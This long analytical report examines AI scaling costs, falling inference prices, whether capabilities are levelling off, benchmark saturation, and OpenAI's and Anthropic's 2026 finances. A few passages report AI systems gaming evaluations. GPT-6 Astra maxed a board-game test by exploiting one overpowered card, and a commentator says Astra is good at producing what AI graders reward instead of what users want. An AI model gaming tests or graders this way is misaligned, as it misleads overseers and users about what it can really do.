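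Epoch AI estimates that the cost of doing a given job generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that takes a $50,000 run today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. Epoch says the trend may slow, because very small models may never become good general agents. The trend may also look faster than it is, because small models trained by imitation tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

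Epoch AI also doubts that RL scales as badly as Ord estimates. His slopes come from a handful of points on charts whose details OpenAI did not publish. The labelled version of the o1 chart shows what range the axes cover but adds no points. A better RL method can also change the slope. In one academic comparison, at much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as the standard one. If RL's slope doubled while inference's stayed the same, the two would be equally effective and Ord's ten-thousandfold increase would shrink to a hundredfold. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute carefully while it was such a small part of the total cost.

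The two sides of the cost debate are mostly describing different customers. The price declines that Epoch AI reports benefit customers who want last year's best performance. They do much less to lower the price of this year's best performance, which is the price that matters if companies have to sell the newest model to pay for the next. Even so, falling prices mean that an ability too expensive to sell widely at launch can bring in a lot of money two years later.

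### How RL scales in later experiments

Academic teams have since measured RL scaling more directly, though on smaller models. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), found that an S-shaped curve fits better than the power laws of pre-training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute. It starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling, A. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the gain and a hundred times gives 99%, so any further compute can add at most the last 1%.

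This is worse for RL than Ord's straight line, which has no ceiling until the score reaches 100%. But the ceiling depends on the model and training method. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024 and since updated, reports that the study by Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time and that model size made the most difference. With a sixth of the RL compute, a larger model overtook one with 8 billion parameters. Pre-training a bigger model can therefore make later RL more effective, which a fixed exchange rate between pre-training and RL doesn't account for. Khatri and colleagues tested the models on held-out problems of the same kind as those they trained on, so the curves are little evidence of how well the skills carry over to other work.

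Nobody can tell from outside where frontier models sit on such a curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that the flattening usually appears late, beyond what most teams can afford, and that before then a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the curve. Both fit the data very well. Beyond the data, they predicted results in mathematics highly reliably up to about twice the compute, but were less reliable in coding and planning. That range is very small compared with the factors of 10,000 and a million over which Ord extrapolates, and the same limit applies to forecasts that the line will stay straight.

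### How fast prices fall

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from less than twofold a year to more than seventyfold, mainly because they measure different things.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the price of running whole benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by its token prices, which they collected from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They kept the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, then estimated how the price of reaching a given score changed over time. They estimated that it fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points it is compatible with no fall.

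The same data support Ord's worry about the frontier. The cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because record-setting models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the price of a run constant, so a good part of the progress on that test came from spending more per question. Holding the price constant made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, possibly because RL had improved the models on those tests without making them costlier to run.

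*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds something closer to an official price index. It combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale drawn from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a token changed for a model of constant capability. The index fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), but it did not fall between January and July 2026. Hardly any sellers cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they released better models at similar prices.

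An August version of the paper also included a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data can't show whether the price rose or fell. The numbers of tokens per task came from a single round of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month.

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a much faster fall, of 13-fold a year. Zhu says this estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance since 2023, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model above each of several scores on a combined index and found a median fall of 73-fold. Averaging the results differently gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one extreme case.

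| Estimate | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | A token from a model of constant capability, averaged over models on sale | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given benchmark score, among the best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI | A given level of performance, by the cheapest route | 13-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla | A given score on a combined index, from the cheapest model | 73-fold (median) |

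A customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months should see a fall in costs nearer the middle of this table than the top, while one who stays with the same model sees almost none. The five- to tenfold range seems the most useful for judging Ord's argument, because it includes the tokens used for reasoning and is based on many models. It may overstate the fall for work unlike the benchmarks, and it doesn't cover 2026.

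### Ten times the tokens at a fifth of the price

Suppose a routine task takes a million tokens, a harder one takes ten million, and tokens cost $10 per million. Suppose also that the price of tokens from a good enough model falls by a factor of five each year.

| Year | Price per million tokens | Routine task | Harder task (10 million tokens) | Newest task, if its tokens grow tenfold each year |
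|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $10 | $100 | $10 |
| 1 | $2 | $2 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $4 | $40 |
| 3 | $0.08 | $0.08 | $0.80 | $80 |

The harder task costs $100 at first and falls to $10, the original price of the routine task, after about 17 months, which illustrates Epoch AI's point that a given task gets cheaper over time. But Ord points out that a company's newest tasks can still get more expensive. If the company uses ten times more tokens every year to keep its newest model at the frontier, the cost of its newest task doubles each year, even though tokens get five times cheaper. The company can pass this increase on to customers as long as each new task is worth at least twice as much to them as the last.

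The outcome depends heavily on how fast token prices fall. If they fall tenfold each year, the newest task always costs $10. If they fall by Zhu's 40% a year, the newest task costs $60 after one year and $2,160 after three, and the harder task takes four and a half years to fall to $10.

The supply of computing capacity also limits longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that pace, giving every existing user ten times as many tokens would use up about 18 months of growth, leaving none for new customers.

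## Whether AI capabilities are levelling off

Pre-training brings smaller gains as runs get larger, and reinforcement learning gets more expensive as it grows, but neither fact settles whether capabilities have begun to level off. Some researchers think capabilities must level off because language models lack something that more compute can't supply. Their main arguments are specific enough to check against the models of 2026.

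### Learning on the job

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, object that language models don't learn from doing a job. A new employee makes fewer mistakes in the tenth week than in the first, but a model starts each conversation with the same fixed parameters and can use past experience only by reading notes or earlier text. A model that got steadily better at an unfamiliar task through practice would be evidence against this objection.

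Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested whether models improve at Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game, when they play it repeatedly and keep notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs, and they stayed far below an expert who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. "Fatigue" makes a player lose cards, and a day ends when the cards run out. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue a round, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few different decks, although the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst.

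By October the result had changed. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that in one experimental setting Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and that other frontier models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra got perfect scores on more than half its attempts, but Epoch AI found that it did so by exploiting one overpowered card, a trick the best human player had also found. The card is now banned from the test.

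Models can now learn something from practice, but they do it through their notes. Epoch AI dropped its longer runs of 18 playthroughs because the extra practice added so little. Ten playthroughs would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, so the test covers about a week of work and can't show whether a model would keep improving over months in a job.

### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, argues that models generalise much worse than people and need far more examples. A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words by age 20. The largest training sets that developers have disclosed contain more than 100,000 times as many. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, explains the gap differently. He points out that a small child has taken in more raw data through the eyes than a language model gets from text, so the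 model may need a different kind of data.

A model that matched today's best models after training on only a human lifetime's worth of text would refute Sutskever's argument, but no frontier developer has reported one. Trained models have, however, become much better at picking up small new tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models in simple game-like environments without giving them the rules. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5% in the foundation's tests. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the foundation's standard set-up, Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Some of that gain may come from training on similar puzzles, which outsiders can't check.

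### Work that a program can't mark

Karpathy also argues that AI most easily automates work that software can verify. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so models would improve quickly at mathematics and code, and more slowly at writing, planning and judgement. If he is wrong, models should improve about as fast at work that is hard to score as at work that software can verify.

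METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete whole freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The best system still failed about five projects in six, but a sixfold gain in nine months suggests that progress is not confined to mathematics and code. AI systems also seem to be improving at work that is hard to mark, though from a much lower starting point. For the hardest judgements, such as what is worth testing, METR's result was zero,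 but a single result cannot show how fast systems are improving.

### The physical world

LeCun and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, argue that predicting text does not give a model a reliable grasp of objects, causes and consequences. If they are right, the model's plans should fail in unfamiliar physical situations. If robots controlled by language models coped with such situations, that would be strong evidence against their view.

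Robotics results provide some early evidence on whether AI capabilities are levelling off. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, and that it beat most purpose-built systems on RoboDojo, a simulated test with a two-armed robot. Mowshowitz quotes both claims in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Mowshowitz also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on another robotics benchmark, Ember-0, about twice the previous best. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

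These results are evidence against the idea that such models can't handle the physical world at all. They are weaker evidence of reliability, since a 96% success rate means one failure in 25 on a fairly repetitive job. LeCun could also reply that a model trained on images and robot data is no longer the text predictor he was criticising. That reply would preserve his argument about text but weaken it as a forecast that frontier AI will stall, because developers can add the other data.

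*The End of AI Exponentiation* (Kebande, 2026) argues that exponential progress is ending because of doubts about reasoning, scarce data, high costs and speculative investment. The paper argues that these pressures exist but does not measure a slowdown. The indices are more useful for measuring one.

### What the indices show

The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI.

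| Date | Model at or near the top | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 |

The index rose 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 15 points a year, which is no slower than the trend. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 tied for first place.

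A short pause in the index is weak evidence that capabilities are levelling off, because the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about three points either way. At 14 points a year, three points is about 11 weeks of progress.

METR's time horizons are harder to read. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve that is roughly:

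chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it has a one-half chance of success), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that β is 1 and the longest tasks in the suite take 16 hours. A model with a 30-hour horizon would complete 65% of them, and a model with a 60-hour horizon would complete 79%. If the suite has only ten tasks of that length, completing one or two more of them can raise the estimate from 30 hours to 60.

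The choice of tasks also affects estimates of shorter time horizons. In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite and measured the same models again. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still rising fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some of them remained on an exponential path.

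A separate suite, which tests models without letting them write out their reasoning, has the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place the model's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, because the model solved nearly all the tasks. Even eight minutes is longer than the researchers' earlier median forecast, which was that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028.

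The slowdown that Ord expects from costlier RL has therefore not appeared in the ECI. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted for much the same reason that time horizons, then growing about tenfold a year, would probably grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027. METR's measurements of the longest time horizons are too uncertain to show whether this slowdown has begun.

### How a test can hide progress or exaggerate it

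A benchmark with a fixed set of questions stops registering progress once models answer nearly all of them. Suppose that ability rises by one unit a year and the score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | – |
| −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points |
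| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points |

Ability rises at a steady rate, but the scores appear to take off and then plateau. The ECI reduces this problem by putting tests of different difficulty on one scale, though it still needs some tests that the best models can't yet solve.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, moved through most of that curve in 14 months. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that the best model solved about 5% of the problems when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Any later model can gain at most two points, however much better it is.

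Faulty questions can keep scores below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for a fifth of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 80% and appear to have stopped improving. In 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, which raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The early and late Tier 4 scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but the corrections alone could not explain a rise from 5% to 98%.

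Changing the harness can have the opposite effect. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, passes it information and manages its memory. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3 both with a standard harness for every developer and with one called the Provider Adapter. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, explains that the adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work.

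| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7%, $26,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3%, $24,200 | 100%, $4,100 |

From September to November, the score rose by less than eight points on the standard harness. On the adapter, it hardly changed, although the cost fell by nearly four-fifths. The gain appears to be 37 points only if September's standard score is compared with November's adapter score. The adapter may be closer to what customers get, but only the standard harness allows a fair comparison with earlier models.

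Developers can also choose which runs to report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI noted in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model's scores were the maximum at any effort setting. If scores vary randomly by about two points between runs, the best of five will be about 2.3 points above the average. This difference is small compared with a 30-point gain, but similar to the gap between rival models.

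### Earlier claims of a plateau

The ECI shows one standstill, when GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after March 2023. Epoch AI notes that no later model has led for much more than three months. The top score began rising again in spring 2024, and Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the index's growth to April of that year. Reports that scaling had hit a wall came that autumn, as the first reasoning models were appearing.

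The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 set off another round of debate about a plateau. Marcus called the model overdue and underwhelming, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI would get much better. They had some reason to be disappointed, because GPT-5 scored only three points higher on the ECI than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, but frequent releases had divided that large improvement into small steps. Although the frontier barely moved for three months after GPT-5, it had gained more than 12 points by June 2026.

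These episodes are a good reason to distrust claims of a plateau based on one release or one quarter. They are weaker evidence that progress will always resume, because a new method like reasoning may not arrive to end the next standstill.

Safety decisions in 2026 make short-run trends even harder to interpret. OpenAI put a two-week summer pause on RL training intended for deployment, and delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused riskier RL environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September. Reuters reported that, after internal safety tests, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October.

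At the ECI's usual pace, a two-week pause lowers the best public score by about half a point from where it would otherwise be, and a two-month delay in releasing a model lowers it by a little over two points. Such delays could keep scores flat for a quarter without any loss of technical progress, but not for a year. Safeguards can also lower a public model's score directly if the model refuses test questions or passes them to a weaker model.

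Publicly released models may understate the capabilities companies have internally. METR investigated Anthropic's internal models and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

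On Epoch AI's public scores, Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 22 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. Some of the faster growth was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, because Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind the frontier and Fable 5 was at the top.

### Slower gains on real work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes the best-documented case that benchmarks exaggerate progress. In a September 2026 post, he interpreted OpenAI's data as showing that success on the company's own research tasks had been flat from January to July. OpenAI's summer pauses can't explain much of this plateau because they came mostly after July.

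In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked in November at the length of task that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time in real internal work. He finds that this length grew from June to October, but far more slowly than predicted by extrapolations of METR's chart or by the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress. He finds the same gap in data from Google. He argues that benchmark designers favour tasks with clear success conditions, while real research is messier.

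Such data are hard to interpret because employees choose what to delegate. If staff give a model two-hour tasks in January and six-hour tasks in July, its success rate could stay the same even though it now handles tasks three times as long. Measuring task length at a fixed success rate corrects for this only if the tasks are as clearly defined in July as they were in January, and staff who trust the model more may well give it vaguer problems. Naam's evidence is still closer than a benchmark score to what customers pay for, and it suggests that extrapolating directly from METR's chart to real jobs is unwise.

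An experiment can avoid the problem by fixing the task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Fable 5 scores 7.5 points higher on the ECI, so in this case the gain on the index came with a practical benefit. But the pilot was small, and its results were easy to measure, as in the tasks where Karpathy would expect models to do well.

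Models do worse when the employer sets the standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its capability index.

### GPT-6.2 and the gap between scores and usefulness

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. A Chinese review, 爱范儿's *GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026), lists the official gains. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, Astra scored 5.2 points above its predecessor at less than a third of the cost. It came second on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. But on the company's coding index, Astra did no better than the previous generation, and Sol fell by three points.

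Many users disliked Astra. Mowshowitz collected mostly negative reactions, and describes the model as highly intelligent but bad at working out what the user wants. At Every, a company that tries new models on its own work, nobody in a team of 30 loved Astra. They found it worse at writing than earlier models and too quick to stop when building software. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more to do to make its models pleasant to work with. People with hard technical problems were happier, and one said Astra had finished a mathematics project after two months of work with Opus 5.5.

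These reactions are not a random sample, and people with complaints may be more likely to post. They also conflict with some test results. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 followed instructions in 78.1% of especially hard prompts, up from 62.5% for GPT-6. TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT* also reports that the model handled a change of plan well. The complaints and the test results can both be accurate, because following a detailed instruction is different from inferring an unstated wish. Mowshowitz also thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward. Training against such graders could raise scores without making the work better for the person who asked for it.

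Progress also varies between tasks, which average scores do not show. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored 56% on one programming test, up from 37% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but 68% on another, down from 72%. The newer model would be slightly worse for a customer whose work resembles the second test.

Professional work often has a pass mark as well. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it benefits from finding gaps, but the strict standard is reasonable for a tax return. Suppose a job has 20 independent requirements and the model must meet at least 19. If it meets each requirement 80% of the time, it will pass about 7% of jobs. At 90% it will pass 39%, and at 95% it will pass 74%. A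 model can therefore improve a lot before an accountant finds it useful, and then become useful rather suddenly.

AI models may already be good enough for easier work. Mowshowitz expects Claude Fable 5.2 to be no appreciable improvement on Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and Anthropic recommends the cheaper model for most tasks.

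## What OpenAI and Anthropic earn, lose and have promised to spend

A better model helps pay for its successor only if customers spend more on it, and the developers' accounts show whether they do. Anthropic filed its prospectus (an S-1) on 26 October 2026 and added results through September on 2 November. OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially. Most of OpenAI's figures come from investors and unnamed insiders who talk to journalists, so those figures are less reliable.

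### How the accounts work

Frontier AI companies sell subscriptions at a fixed monthly price and metered use billed by the token. Metered use made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by the research firm Sacra. Metered customers pay more as they give the model more work, but most can also cut their spending without cancelling anything. About 100 million people pay OpenAI for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The rest bring in advertising revenue at most.

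In 2025 OpenAI took in $13.1 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). Its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was 33%. That left about $4.3 billion for everything else, mainly research compute and staff. OpenAI had aimed for a margin of 46%, but demand exceeded its forecasts and it had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice. In February 2026 it expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training.

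The operating result is revenue minus all of these costs. An adjusted operating result leaves some of them out, chiefly the shares a company gives its staff, which cost it no cash. The net result also includes items from outside the business, such as interest and changes in the value of financial contracts. Free cash flow is the cash that operations bring in minus capital expenditure. A company is burning cash when its free cash flow is negative.

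Anthropic's results for the same six months look very different depending on which of these measures is used. The figures come from *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

| Measure | Anthropic, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion |
| Operating result | −$0.69 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | +$1.62 billion |
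| Net result | −$80.7 billion |
| Cash from operations | +$3.93 billion |
| Free cash flow | +$3.45 billion |

A fast-growing company's annualised revenue, often based on a single month's sales, is much higher than the revenue it books for the year. OpenAI expects to book about $35 billion in 2026, although its annualised revenue had reached nearly $50 billion by September. OpenAI's annualised figure combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so a month of unusually heavy use can raise it even if usage then returns to normal.

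### Why Anthropic lost $80.7 billion on paper

Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that investors could convert into shares. Accounting rules require a company to record a loss when such notes become more valuable. If a note converts into shares worth $1 billion and the share price rises 2.5-fold, the company records a loss of about $1.5 billion, though it pays no cash. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, about 2.5 times as much. The resulting charges came to $72.4 billion in the first half and made up most of Anthropic's net loss.

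The operating loss, a much better guide to the business, was $693 million, down from $2.14 billion a year earlier. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the half-year, or 55% of revenue, compared with 201% in the first half of 2025. Compute spending grew nearly fourfold over that year, while revenue grew 14-fold. The 55% covers research as well as serving customers, so Anthropic came close to paying for its research compute out of sales.

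Anthropic's revenue rose 47% to $16.96 billion in the third quarter, after a 144% rise in the second, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the fall in its margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more than capacity it books years ahead. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. The quarter's results also included about $2 billion of charges for matching charitable donations. Excluding those charges and the cost of staff shares, Anthropic made an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue.

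Some of this revenue may not last. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, and it expects to lose part of that as enforcement improves. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of sales over the same period, though their share fell from 36% in the first quarter to 21% in the third.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

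Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from about $600 billion to almost $900 billion. They mostly count different things.

| Total | What it covers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| $269 billion | Minimum payments to Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) | Largely payable whatever Anthropic uses, with some exceptions |
| $441 billion | The non-cancellable 70% of seven large contracts | Payable whatever Anthropic uses |
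| $630 billion | All seven contracts | Anthropic can cancel about 30% |
| Up to $807 billion | A New York Times tally of agreements over the coming decade | Includes sums that depend on conditions, such as how much capacity suppliers deliver |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the November filing, running to 2045 | Includes short-term deals, leases that have not begun and contracts signed after September |

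Tully's $441 billion is probably the best single figure for what Anthropic must pay regardless of demand, although it excludes anything the company has signed since the first filing. The largest known conditional commitment is an agreement to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice once initial periods run out in early 2027.

The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. (It is a coincidence that the second figure is so close to the $441 billion of non-cancellable contracts.) If the $447.5 billion includes the first year's payments, Anthropic will owe an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Its annualised revenue at the end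 of October 2026 was $81 billion, so its revenue has to keep growing just to cover the compute it has already ordered.

At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion in revenue that it had yet to book, less than 2% of its own spending commitments.

### The November share sale

Anthropic's stock-market debut raised enough money to fund the company for a long time. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a debut. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that $79.4 billion of this went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Anthropic was also raising $26 billion by selling shares privately at the same price, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest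 stock-market debut ever*.

Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The proceeds of both sales would bring that to roughly $237 billion before fees and later spending, more than half of what it has agreed to pay by the end of 2030. Mowshowitz calculates that before the sales Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion.

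The sale is weaker evidence of investors' confidence than its size suggests. The private buyers included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, which supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity and so have their own reasons to keep it growing. The price also valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, when some investors had been talking of $2 trillion a few weeks earlier. The shares later fell below $83, but by early December they were trading 45% above that price.

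### OpenAI's year

OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 but less in the second. The figures for the first two quarters come from *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026), and those for the third come from *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin). The table shows adjusted operating results, and Anthropic's are calculated from the margins it published.

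| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | – | $4.7 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion | $11.6 billion | +$2.2 billion |
| Third | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | $17.0 billion | +$2.5 billion |

OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including the cost of staff shares, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026). Anthropic's reported loss of $567 million also includes that cost. Press reports often compare Anthropic's figure with a $10.9 billion loss for OpenAI, which leaves staff shares out.

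OpenAI's margin improved from −150% to −109% between the second and third quarters even though its loss grew. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion. A company can improve its margin this way for several quarters while needing more outside money in each one.

OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, up from the $25 billion it forecast in February, and another $40 billion in 2027. It said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would cover about three years at this rate. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026) describes a July presentation in which OpenAI projected $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure and $262 billion of other spending, for a total burn of $278 billion. If that total still holds, OpenAI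 will need at least another $100 billion from investors or lenders by 2030.

The $856 billion is what OpenAI plans to spend. Its compute commitments are lower, at around $750 billion by the end of the decade, and how much of that it could cancel is not public. Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is not directly comparable, because half of it falls due after 2030. Anthropic has promised about $450 billion by the end of 2030, less than OpenAI, although Anthropic has the larger revenue.

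Investors have become harder to persuade. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. In the autumn it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early December it had raised only about $15 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). People close to the deal told the Financial Times that OpenAI had pressed existing investors hard to put in more. The $1.25 trillion valuation is still well above the company's $852 billion valuation earlier in the year. OpenAI has put off its own public share sale until 2027.

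### Why $70 billion became $50 billion

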